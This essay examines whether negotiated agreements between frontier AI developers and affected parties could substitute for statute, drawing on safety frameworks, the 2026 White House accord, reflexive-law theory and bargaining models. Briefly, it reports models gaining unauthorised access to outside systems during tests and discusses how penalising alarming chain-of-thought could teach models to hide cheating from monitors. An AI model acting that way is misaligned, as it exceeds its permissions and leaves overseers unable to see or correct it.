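# Can negotiated agreements between AI developers and affected parties substitute for statute?

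## What is being compared: promises, agreements and statutes

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, work for long stretches on a computer without supervision and answer expert questions in biology and chemistry. The same abilities could help somebody attack a power grid or build a weapon, and a developer might lose control of its model. Many people therefore want developers to take precautions, such as testing a model before release and holding it back if the risk is too high.

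Some legislatures have begun to impose such duties by statute, a rule that binds everyone in its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. But the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and developers do much of their safety work because they said they would. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes, alone or at a government's request, and that no counterparty can enforce, even if it is signed. A negotiated agreement is a set of obligations that a developer bargains over with a counterparty and that the counterparty can enforce.

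Agreements largely substitute for statute in setting Nordic wages. No Nordic country has a general statutory minimum wage. Trade unions and employers set pay in collective agreements, and legislatures mostly leave the terms to them. Under the same approach, AI developers would bargain over tests and safeguards with the people their systems affect.

### One duty on five legal footings

A developer's duty to test a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it can vary greatly in legal force, even if its wording stays the same.

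| Arrangement | Who can demand the test | What follows if the developer skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral promise | Nobody outside the company | Criticism, perhaps departures of staff or customers |
| Government-brokered pledge | Nobody with a legal claim, though the government can press | Embarrassment, and a higher chance of legislation |
| Contract with a counterparty | The counterparty | Damages, termination, or a sanction that the contract names |
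| Enforced self-regulation | A public authority, on terms the company wrote | A legal penalty |
| Statute | A public authority, on terms the legislature wrote | Fines, recall or a ban on sale |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good example of a unilateral promise. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to it, and the company's board approves them after consulting a trust that helps to govern the company. The company has revised the policy eight times since September 2023. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedures. The policy's governance rules do not give that reviewer the power to order a test or stop a release.

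A company in this position can change its promise, so it rarely needs to break it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six ways of governing AI, points out that when Anthropic revised the policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand reasons or impose consequences. Under ordinary law, a consumer protection agency can still pursue a company that misdescribes its practices, but a company that openly withdraws a promise has usually deceived nobody.

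When a government brokers companies' pledges, it adds an audience and an implied threat. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from a group of companies that grew to 15. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) summarises one of them as ensuring that products are safe before public release. On September 29, 2026 President Trump and the executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a more detailed accord. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists as internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the other three.

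Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it. A government's leverage over a company that skips its test is the prospect of a law, which looked unlikely here because Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

A party to a contract can sue if the other side breaks it. Suppose a hospital group buys access to a model under a contract that requires the developer to test each new version before release. If the developer skips a test, the hospital group can end the contract or claim damages. But damages are usually based on the claimant's own loss, so a hospital group that suffered no harm recovers little, even if the untested model put thousands of other people at risk. Those people generally cannot enforce a contract they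 did not sign unless it gives them that right. An effective safety contract therefore has to specify its own sanction, such as a fixed sum per breach or an arbitrator who can order the developer to delay a release.

Contracts and pledges can be hard to tell apart. In May 2026 the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations so far, and says developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. This gives the centre real access, but the announcement speaks of "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no penalty or power to delay a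 release. On the public evidence, these agreements look like contracts but bind developers no more than a pledge would. Similarly, Rost notes that Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, change a model or hold one back.

The terms may also be unpublished. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People who would be endangered by a skipped test can hardly complain of a breach if they have never seen the terms.

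Under enforced self-regulation, a statute imposes the obligation, but the company writes its content. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, with civil penalties of up to $1 million. The law holds the developer to whatever pre-release test its framework contains, whether detailed or vague.

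When a legislature or regulator writes the duty, the developer loses that choice. American law on medical devices is the clearest case. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices before they go on sale, including more than 1,250 that use AI, and can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates the agency's accountability "strong" and that of voluntary commitments "failing". This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of statute, because most of those devices are narrow systems whose performance a reviewer can still assess. Rost concedes that one cannot tell from six cases whether good institutions or simple technology explain the better rating.

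Legal force also doesn't guarantee that a test checks for the right thing. China requires providers of public-facing generative AI that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment before release. This requirement comes from a regulator's measures, but it is binding like a statute. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese rules of this kind focus mainly on content and ordinary security, and much less on preventing catastrophe.

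### What a frontier safety framework contains

California makes developers keep to a frontier safety framework, which several of them had already written for themselves. A framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Nine specify when evaluations take place, and seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities, so that a weak test does not make the model look harmless. All twelve describe safeguards on the use of a released model,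 and eleven describe protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

Stopping rules differ in strength. OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold, above which the company does not deploy a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a "Critical" threshold, above which it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic's current policy promises delay only when the company has a clear lead over its competitors or when all the competitors at the same level can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. The company remains free to pause in other situations.

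A framework of this sort can have any of the five footings. Sixteen companies pledged at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024, to set risk thresholds and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risk below them. Four more joined later. A union or a large customer could in principle put the same text into a contract, but whoever enforced it would have to measure the risk, which is difficult. Anthropic (2026), introducing the third version of its policy, reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A counterparty would need a clearer standard to prove a breach.

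### Who bears the effects, and who can bargain

An affected party is a person or group that bears the effects of an AI system. Some affected parties have something that a developer or its customers need. Workers can withhold their labour, individually or together through a union. Authors and publishers own copyright, so they can refuse a licence or sue. A town that a company has picked for a data centre may control planning permission, land or water. Each of these groups is small enough to organise and has, or can appoint, a representative with the authority to sign an agreement for it.

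The general public has neither advantage. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, nearly everybody is an affected party, but each person's stake before the event is small and uncertain, and no organisation has a mandate to sign for them all. People abroad use the same models, or suffer from their misuse, but cannot vote in the developer's home country. Future people cannot negotiate. Rost draws on political theory to ask whether affected parties can in practice challenge, review and override decisions, and finds that under voluntary commitments they can do none of these.

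The groups best able to bargain mostly have their own grievances to settle, such as lost jobs, unpaid use of books, or noise and water use, while the gravest risks fall largely on people who cannot bargain. A union could demand testing before release, but its members would have to accept lower wages or a longer dispute to get it, and everyone else would benefit without giving anything up.

Governments can bargain on the public's behalf, and the American testing agreements are an attempt to do so, but governments also have aims of their own. NIST lists national security and a clear view of international AI competition among the purposes of its agreements. The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name within 15 months of its founding, and its remit stopped covering questions of bias and discrimination. The American centre has since been renamed CAISSI, and in November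 2026 its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). How hard a negotiator bargains, or whether it bargains much at all, may depend on the president it answers to.

### Four meanings of "substitute"

People who say that agreements can substitute for statute may mean different things. The strongest claim is that agreements can remove the need to ever pass a statute. Nordic countries set pay in roughly this way, and Trump's position that AI companies should police themselves is close to this claim.

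A more modest claim is that an agreement can serve until a statute exists, though that can take a long time if the agreement removes the pressure to legislate. In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies explicitly stated that they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. The 2026 accord is vaguer, allowing that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and its signatories read it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

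Agreements can also fill in the details of an existing statute. The European Union's AI Act places binding obligations on the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice spells out how to meet them. A company that declines to sign must show another way that it complies. An agreement can put a statute into practice too. If a law required independent testing before release, the developer and the tester would still have to settle which version of the model to hand over, who may see the results and how to protect secrets. The American testing agreements already deal with such matters, including work in classified settings, but no statute requires the testing.

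Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for another. For example, if a code of practice works well under the AI Act, that is only weak evidence that it would work without the Act.

### Four tests

The same questions apply to each meaning. Who bargains, and does that party bear the risk or only represent those who do? Who enforces, and what sanctions can they impose?

Coverage is the share of the people and companies a standard is meant for that an agreement actually binds or protects. The 2026 accord has six corporate signatories. No Chinese developer has signed it, and neither have Microsoft and Amazon, which both have frontier safety frameworks. Even high coverage may give too much reassurance, since a single dangerous model from a company that never signed could cause the harm that all the signatories had agreed to prevent.

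The last point of comparison is what happens to outsiders, the companies that have not signed what their competitors have signed. An outsider can free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any itself. It can also overtake its competitors while they are testing. Anthropic's experience shows how much this matters. Its earlier policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, the one that would have set it back most if rivals carried on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's reasoning that unilateral commitments make little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, stresses that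 the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

### Why the Nordic comparison, and where it may fail

Nordic labour standards are the natural comparison because unions and employers' associations there have had to settle all four questions, over many decades and across whole economies. They negotiate the agreements, can enforce them through courts and industrial action, and have long experience with employers who would rather not be bound. Few other fields have relied so heavily on the parties to set an important standard for so long.

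A worker who gets less than the agreed wage, however, can see it on a payslip, and is also the one who loses by it. Wage disputes also recur, so an employer that cheats this year faces the same union in the next round, and both sides learn from a bad agreement and write a better one. An AI developer that skips a test may see no ill effect for years, and the people it endangered may never find out. A catastrophe may come once and without warning, and there may be no next round in which to penalize the developer.

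The contrast is less stark than that, because smaller failures do recur. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord of that month includes a request that companies make sure their models do not hack systems in unintended ways, which suggests that the parties can learn from near misses. Some duties are also about as easy to check as a payslip. An outsider with the right to ask can establish whether a developer ran a test before release and whether it published the result. It is much harder to establish whether the test would have caught the danger, and the parties to wage agreements have never had to deal with a problem like that.

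## Legal theory: the case for regulating procedures and leaving outcomes to the parties

Like a union or a customer, a legislature does not know which safety test would catch the danger, so it would have difficulty requiring the right one. In *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner proposed that legislators who cannot specify a good result should specify who decides, by what procedure and with what powers, and leave the result to the parties. He called this reflexive law.

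### Three ways to deal with a contract

Teubner contrasts reflexive law with two older kinds, and illustrates all three with a disputed contract. Suppose a hospital group has bought access to an AI model and signed away any right to see the developer's test results. Under formal law, the liberal ideal of the nineteenth century, a judge checks only whether the two sides validly agreed. Under substantive law, which grew with the welfare state, legislators and judges care about the outcome, and might require every such contract to include a right to see the test results.

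Under reflexive law, legislators regulate the conditions of bargaining and leave the terms to the parties. They try to equalise bargaining power, and they set up mechanisms that make the parties consider the effects on other people. Within those limits, the hospital group and the developer can agree on any terms they like.

Teubner wanted legislators to redistribute rights where fair bargaining required it, whereas deregulation takes the existing distribution of power and property as given.

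### Why laws aimed at outcomes fail

Teubner builds on the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described modern society as a set of specialised systems, such as the economy, science, education and law, each with its own criteria. A company responds to prices, for example, and a court to legal rules. To steer a company towards a chosen result, legislators need a model of how it will react. Teubner argues that the models needed for comprehensive planning would soon become too complex for any legal system to handle.

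Legislators therefore work from cruder models, and their laws tend to go wrong. Some have no effect, and others change behaviour but destroy something people valued, as critics of the welfare state said had happened in schools and social services. Teubner concludes that each field has to develop ways to limit the harm it does to the others, and that the most legislators can do is build the institutions in which this happens.

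He also takes an argument about legitimacy from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People who disagree about ultimate values have no shared standard for judging a result, but they may still accept it if the procedure that produced it was fair.

The argument from complexity is weaker than it seems, because legislators can limit the lead in petrol without a model of the oil industry, as long as they can measure lead and know roughly how much is tolerable. Teubner's argument fits frontier AI better, because nobody can yet measure the risk of a catastrophe with much confidence. Teubner called his conclusion "merely hypothetical" and said it needed strong empirical testing.

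### Collective bargaining and its conditions

Collective bargaining is Teubner's best example of reflexive law. Labour law shapes the organisations that bargain, sets their procedures and widens or narrows their powers. It is meant to balance the two sides, but controls wages only indirectly.

The idea is older than Teubner's name for it. Dukes and Streeck (2020), in *Labour Constitutions and Occupational Communities*, trace it to Hugo Sinzheimer, a lawyer who helped to write Germany's 1919 constitution. In Sinzheimer's scheme, statutes set the procedural rules, and unions and employers negotiated the substance. The state could still step in to protect individuals or the common good. If it legislated on a substantive matter such as unfair dismissal, unions and employers could replace the statutory rules only with ones more generous to workers.

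Teubner was less confident about consumers. Germany had organisations that tested products and represented buyers, but he called consumer law a "shaky example". He wrote that the strategy necessarily fails if inequalities of power and information remain after the attempt to remove them. Judges could then use broad standards such as good faith to approximate the bargain that more equal parties might have struck. He admitted that this could easily turn into mere moralising.

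Blankenburg (1984), in *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, objected that even the labour example reverses the order of events. Workers created collective bargaining by organising, often illegally, and forcing managers to negotiate through strikes, slow-downs and boycotts. Legislators later tried to control the conflict. When Britain imposed new procedures in the early 1970s, unions boycotted them and the law did not last.

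Law may be able to sustain bargaining however it began, so Teubner's description of labour law may still be right. But Blankenburg's history makes it doubtful that legislators can create bargaining where the weaker side has no power of its own. Sinzheimer's scheme also relied on a united national union movement. Dukes and Streeck report that as collective bargaining has shrunk, statutory rules have become relatively more important, including some that legislators had meant only as a minimum. They want labour law to return to its procedural core.

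Within companies and other organisations, Teubner no longer requires equal power. He mainly wants structures that make an organisation sensitive to the harm it does to others. The board committees and internal checking teams in the White House accord of September 2026 fit this weaker requirement. Blankenburg doubted that such bodies do much on their own. He wrote that whether an advisory board changes an organisation or only absorbs protest depends on who sits on it and what powers they have.

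### The regulatory trilemma

In 1986 Teubner sorted regulatory failures into three types, known as the regulatory trilemma. A law can change nothing, damage the field it regulates, or lose its own coherence as law. Krimpedia, an online criminology encyclopedia, quotes his definitions in its entry *Trilema regulatório*. According to Ubilla's *Legal Forms and Reflexive Legal Forms* (2024), Teubner thought regulators could avoid all three failures if they respected how both the law and the regulated field sustain themselves.

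A developer can obey a law without changing how it releases its models. Suppose a statute requires a risk assessment before every release of a new model. A compliance team could fill in a template that the engineers, who have a launch date to meet, never read.

A law is more likely to do damage when it has real force. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check that reasoning for signs that the model is cheating. If a statute fined developers for every alarming passage, they would have a strong reason to train the model not to write them. The model might still cheat, and developers would have lost one way to notice.

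A law loses its coherence when politics or the regulated industry takes over its content. Judges who could not tell what counts as reasonable testing might adopt the developers' own practices as the legal standard. If a court did this with Anthropic's safety policy, the company could change the standard by revising the policy.

Reflexive law is especially vulnerable to this last failure. Legislators who let companies write their own rules can draw on the companies' knowledge, so the rules are less likely to be irrelevant or harmful. But the companies then control much of what the law requires.

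### Labour law and responsive regulation

Ralf Rogowski and Ton Wilthagen developed Teubner's idea into a school of thought called reflexive labour law. Its scholars start with how people in a field already regulate themselves and ask which legal procedures would help them do it better. They favour statutes like Sweden's co-determination law, which obliges employers to negotiate with unions before important changes. Wilthagen applied the approach to health and safety at work, where a law, instead of trying to list every hazard, can require employers to run a system for finding them.

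Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite also wanted companies to work out many of the details, but their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) puts much more weight on punishment. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. Inspectors start at the base with persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, they move up to warnings, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspending or revoking its licence. If it starts to cooperate, they move back down. Persuasion is enough in most cases because the company knows what would come next. A government can treat a whole industry the same way, allowing self-regulation at first and threatening a statute if it fails.

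Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators and companies would become too friendly. They proposed giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a place in the negotiations and the same right to take the company to court. In his article, Teubner says much less about what happens when a party ignores the procedure.

By this standard, the American government's testing agreements are mostly the base of the pyramid, since they have no announced penalty. The top may also be hard to build, because a threat to close down a developer might not be credible from a government that relies on a handful of them for its national security.

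### Can law steer a field that regulates itself?

Luhmann, whose theory Teubner had borrowed, was unconvinced. In *Einige Probleme mit „reflexivem Recht“* ("Some Problems with Reflexive Law"; Luhmann, 1985), he pointed out that the legal system is closed in the same way as the systems it regulates. If companies translate every legal command into their own terms, they will do the same with a legal procedure. One of his illustrations was evasion. An AI developer told to set up a safety committee might similarly treat it as one more cost and make the important decisions elsewhere.

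Ubilla finds two worries in Luhmann's work. The first is that a legal system that constantly adjusts to new information may no longer give people certainty about what the law requires, which they need even when others break it. The second is that lawyers, who see the world through the distinction between legal and illegal, may be unable to understand how an engineer or an investor sees it.

Teubner had already conceded part of this in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society* (Teubner, 1984), his reply to Blankenburg. He accepted that law can stimulate self-regulation from outside but cannot control it. But he argued that two systems that are opaque to each other can still learn from the regular patterns in their dealings. Ubilla adds that flexible rules can exist within a stable body of older ones, and that legislators can learn from earlier failures. In his view, whether a particular reflexive law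 works is an empirical question.

Teubner's reply fits labour relations and smaller AI failures that recur, but not a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no past cases to learn from.

Blankenburg made a more practical objection, that procedural law usually adds to existing regulation and seldom replaces it. A new procedure gives people new grounds to go to court, and the bodies that supervise it fill the gaps with detailed rules of their own. Teubner answered that he had never promised less law. He expected legal regulation to keep growing and hoped only that its quality would change. Despite the tone of their exchange, neither expected procedural law to do much to reduce regulation, so their arguments offer little support to a developer that hopes to escape regulation by negotiating.

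### Unequal parties

The American legal scholar Richard Abel studied the movement to settle disputes informally outside court, for example through mediation. Teubner reports Abel's objection that, under current social conditions, informality can reinforce unequal power. Formal rights matter most to people who have little other power. For example, a tenant can invoke a rule against a landlord in court, but may have to give up its protection to reach an agreement in mediation.

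A similar problem arises when companies regulate themselves. *Corporate Self-regulation* (Arthurs, 2008) examines whether reflexive labour law is effective and legitimate, and the assumptions behind it. The central difficulty is the lack of countervailing power, meaning another party's ability to penalize the company for breaking its commitments. A union can strike if an employer breaks a collective agreement, but workers may have no remedy except publicity if a company breaks a code of conduct that it wrote alone. Most frontier safety frameworks are more like these codes than like collective agreements.

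Teubner can reply that he made equal bargaining power a condition from the start. That answers the objection but narrows the theory considerably, because it then offers little support for self-regulation by a company with no organised opponent.

### Strict rules can also make companies think

In *Refining Reflexive Environmental Law by Nature and Nurture*, Ross and de Almeida (2024) question the contrast between reflexive law and direct commands. They define reflexivity as a company critically examining its own performance and reorganising itself in response. They argue that self-regulation and compulsory disclosure, which are supposed to encourage this, have proved just as prone to industry capture and rigidity as traditional rules.

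Commands have sometimes made companies rethink what they do. For example, hazardous waste disposal standards were so demanding that some companies redesigned their production and left the scheme altogether. Regulators can also set a level of performance and let each company choose how to reach it. Even the threat of a rule can lead companies building new plants to exceed current standards so that they avoid expensive changes later.

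Ross and de Almeida identify three features that encourage reflexivity, which they call autonomy, accountability and adjustability, and look for them in European environmental directives. Legislators can use these features to identify laws that could make companies think. Ross and de Almeida leave it to later empirical studies to determine whether companies do.

The AI equivalent of the waste standard might be a ban on releasing any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer would have to meet that standard but could choose how, whether by removing the dangerous knowledge, blocking the answers or restricting access. Measurement would again be difficult, because an inspector would need a reliable way to tell whether the developer had succeeded.

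### What the theory predicts for frontier AI

On Teubner's account, bargaining should work well where the parties have the relevant knowledge, their power is roughly equal and the law guarantees the procedure. Frontier AI meets these conditions unevenly.

Developers know far more about their models than legislators do. In a wage dispute, negotiation combines the union's knowledge of what its members need with the employer's knowledge of what it can pay. But much of the important knowledge about the gravest AI risks does not exist yet. When Anthropic's quick biology tests proved inconclusive, for example, the other party in a negotiation could not have supplied the answer. Workers do know which parts of their jobs an AI system does badly, and residents know what a data centre's noise is like at night, so the theory gives more support to agreements on those subjects.

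Bargaining power varies in much the same way. Authors and workers have some, but the general public is in the same weak position as the consumers Teubner discussed. He thought bargaining would fail for consumers unless institutions could make up for the imbalance. A government has enough power to bargain for the public, if its other aims allow it to.

The legal guarantee is the easiest condition to supply, but it is mostly missing. American labour law obliges an employer to bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions. No similar duty obliges an AI developer to bargain with the people who would suffer if someone used its model to start an epidemic. A legislature could create a body to represent them, pay for its experts, and give it access to test results and the right to go to court, but it would need to pass a statute to do so. Teubner's theory therefore supports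 laws that regulate how the parties negotiate and leave the outcome to them, but offers little support for replacing legislation with agreements.

It also suggests what to do until such a body exists. In *Sociological Jurisprudence in Practice*, Teubner (2025) discusses a case, apparently adapted from an American lawsuit, about people who check data for an online platform for at most about €3 an hour. In Teubner's version, the court orders the platform to pay the German minimum wage of €8.50 until the workers have an effective system of collective power. He criticises the court's reasoning but approves of the result. The counterpart for AI would be a statutory minimum of testing and safeguards until the public had a representative strong enough to negotiate something better.

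## Formal models: when a bargain matches a statute

For Teubner, fair bargaining depends on roughly equal power. Economists who model negotiations focus more narrowly on what each side can expect if the talks fail. For a company negotiating with a government, that is usually the risk of a law. Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled such negotiations over pollution in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, and their reasoning also applies to safety rules for AI.

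### Bargaining under the threat of a statute

Suppose a bill would require an AI developer to supply 100 units of safety, such as hours of testing by outside experts, at a cost of 100. The developer could supply the same 100 units for 80 if it could choose how. If the two sides reach no agreement, the bill becomes law with probability p.

Without a deal, the developer expects to pay 100p. Each negotiated unit costs it 0.8, so it will accept a deal of up to 125p units. The regulator expects 100p units if it waits for the vote, so it refuses anything less. When p is 0.3, the deal therefore lies between 30 and 37.5 units. At 30 units, the developer pays 24 instead of an expected 30, and at 37.5 units, the regulator gets 25% more safety than it could expect from the legislature.

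Neither figure is close to 100. A deal can match the statute in full only if 125p is at least 100, which requires p to be at least 0.8. At p = 0.8, the regulator would have to win the whole saving from flexibility to get 100 units, and a developer that bargained well could hold the regulator to 80.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), a working paper on the same kind of model, reached these conclusions in general form. With a single company, there is always a deal that benefits both sides. A higher probability of legislation generally makes the deal stricter, and a high enough probability makes the ideal level of protection possible, though not guaranteed.

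A deal can be attractive for reasons other than flexibility. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, assume that negotiated work costs the same as work under a statute. Both sides still gain, because both prefer a certain, moderate result to a gamble between a strict law and none, and the regulator saves the effort of getting a bill passed. A regulator that counts the company's costs as well as the public's benefits may also settle for less. If each unit of safety in the example is worth 2 to society, the bill and a deal for only 25 units both have an expected net value of 30.

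The example uses invented figures and assumes that a negotiated unit gives as much safety as a statutory one, which is doubtful if the developer's cheaper method is a weaker test. A model also cannot supply the probability of legislation. A federal AI law looked unlikely when the companies signed the White House accord, so the model would predict undemanding terms. The terms were undemanding, though perhaps for other reasons.

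### How a company can weaken the threat

Segerson and Miceli take p, the probability that the bill passes, as given. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can raise p by working harder for the bill, but the company moves first and adopts some safety measures on its own. The regulator then has less to gain from a law, so it puts in less effort and p falls.

Suppose the developer in the example voluntarily supplies 5 units, at a cost of 4, and this lowers p from 0.3 to 0.2. If the talks fail, the regulator now expects 24 units (a 0.2 chance of 100 and a 0.8 chance of 5). The developer expects to pay about 23, which would cover 29 negotiated units. A deal would now provide between 24 and 29 units, down from between 30 and 37.5, so the voluntary work has left the public with less safety.

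A frontier safety framework published before negotiations could have this effect. But Fleckinger and Glachant find that self-regulation improves welfare when the government can legislate but not negotiate. Self-regulation makes no difference to welfare if the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is rather than how likely it is to pass.

The developer may also sign the agreement and then break it. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, assumes that the agreement is not legally binding, so the regulator can only respond to a breach by going back to the legislature. Suppose the developer has agreed to 35 units, which cost 28. If it breaks the agreement, it again faces an expected cost of 30, but later. If it values that later cost at 25 today, less than the 28 it would spend by complying, it does better to sign, do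 nothing and wait for legislation, so the agreement only delays the statute.

Glachant also includes lobbying, and finds that such agreements never reach the ideal level of protection but sometimes do better than the law the legislature would pass. This can happen when legislators resist lobbying and the company cares about the future, because the threat of legislation is then strong. It can also happen when legislators give in easily and the company is impatient, because the law would have been weak anyway.

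Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, gives a less favourable account of programmes in which a government offers companies publicity and modest help for meeting environmental goals. Governments may use these weak tools because political opposition has ruled out anything stronger, in which case the agreement does not replace a statute, since none would have passed.

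### Six developers and the temptation to stay out

One frontier AI developer's precautions partly benefit the others, for example because an accident at one would damage the whole industry's business. Suppose six developers consider an agreement. Signing costs a developer 10 and gives every developer, including the signer, a benefit of 3.

If all six sign, each receives 18, pays 10 and gains 8. A developer that stays out while the other five sign gains 15, since it pays nothing. Whatever the others do, signing costs a developer 10 and brings it only 3, so each is 7 better off staying out. If all six reason this way, none of them signs and they all gain nothing.

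With a sanction of 8 on every outsider, signing becomes the better choice however many others sign, because the sanction exceeds the 7 that an outsider saves. If five others sign, for example, staying out now yields 7, less than the 8 from joining them.

Someone has to impose that sanction and may lose something by doing so. Nordic unions can use sympathy action, in which workers elsewhere refuse to deal with an employer who will not sign an agreement. Large customers or chip suppliers could in principle put similar pressure on an AI developer, but each would prefer that someone else did it.

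### Coalitions that hold without sanctions

Some agreements can survive without an outside enforcer. The economist Scott Barrett studied such agreements in the form of treaties between countries, which have no government above them. Under the usual test, given in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), an agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider by joining. Economists typically model a group that first forms and then chooses its members' actions jointly, while outsiders act alone.

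In the six-developer example, members of a group go ahead with the agreement only if it is large enough to be worth its cost.

| Developers that sign | Gain to each signer | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | -1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | none left outside |

A group of four is stable. If one member leaves, the remaining three would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left gets nothing instead of 2. No outsider wants to join, because joining would reduce its gain from 12 to 5. Groups of five or six are unstable because each member knows that the others would continue without it.

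Four signatures produce a total gain of 32, two-thirds of the 48 available if everyone signed. A more valuable agreement can achieve a smaller share of its possible gain. If each signature benefited every developer by 6 instead of 3, two signers would be enough to make the agreement worthwhile, so the stable group would shrink to two and the developers would achieve only a third of the possible gain.

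Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, was similarly pessimistic about agreements among many countries. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem. Frontier developers may therefore not all be able to cooperate, even though there are few of them.

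The two-thirds figure also relies on each signature adding the same amount of safety. That assumption is reasonable for pollution, where four clean factories out of six reduce the smoke by about two-thirds. If a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, four signatures might achieve much less.

The threat of a statute can keep a partial agreement stable in much the same way. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) considers a regulator that will tax a whole industry unless its companies together meet a target. Suppose the tax would cost each of six developers 60, while meeting the target would cost 180 in total. Three developers can pay 60 each and be no worse off than under the tax, while the other three pay nothing. None of the three that pay would gain by leaving, because the two left in the agreement would have to pay 90 each and would rather accept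 the tax, which the developer that left would then also have to pay.

Dawson and Segerson show that an arrangement like this always exists in their model, so free-riding need not prevent an agreement. The published version adds that the industry as a whole prefers this arrangement to the tax, even though it isn't the cheapest way to meet the target. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000), the terms are a further weakness, because when several companies negotiate with a regulator, the one that takes the hardest line essentially determines the result.

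### What makes cooperation between developers easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies. They argue that the usual incentives to make products safe may be too weak, since customers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. A company that takes extra care may then lose the advantage of being first. They acknowledge that this advantage may not exist, in which case companies have less reason to cut corners.

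They list five factors that help companies cooperate, and most of them correspond to a number in the six-developer example. Shared upside is the 8 that each developer gains if all of them sign. Low exposure means losing little by signing alone, and in the example that loss is 7. Low advantage means gaining little by staying out when everyone else signs, and in the example that extra gain is also 7. Shared downside is the harm to all of them if nobody cooperates, which is zero in the example but could be enormous if a race ended in disaster. The fifth factor is high trust that the others will do their part.

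Trust doesn't help with the original numbers, because a developer that is certain the others will sign still does better by staying out. Suppose instead that a developer's own untested model endangers it so much that staying out while five others sign yields 5 instead of 15. Trust then helps, because a developer does best by signing if it expects the five others to sign, although it still loses 7 if it signs alone.

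Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between countries to build artificial superintelligence is one, so rational states probably wouldn't need strong enforcement of a treaty against it. That conclusion depends on governments believing that the race endangers them. A government that thought it could win safely would face something closer to the original payoffs.

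### Races between frontier developers

Models from 2026 apply these ideas to races that unfold over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two profit-seeking companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

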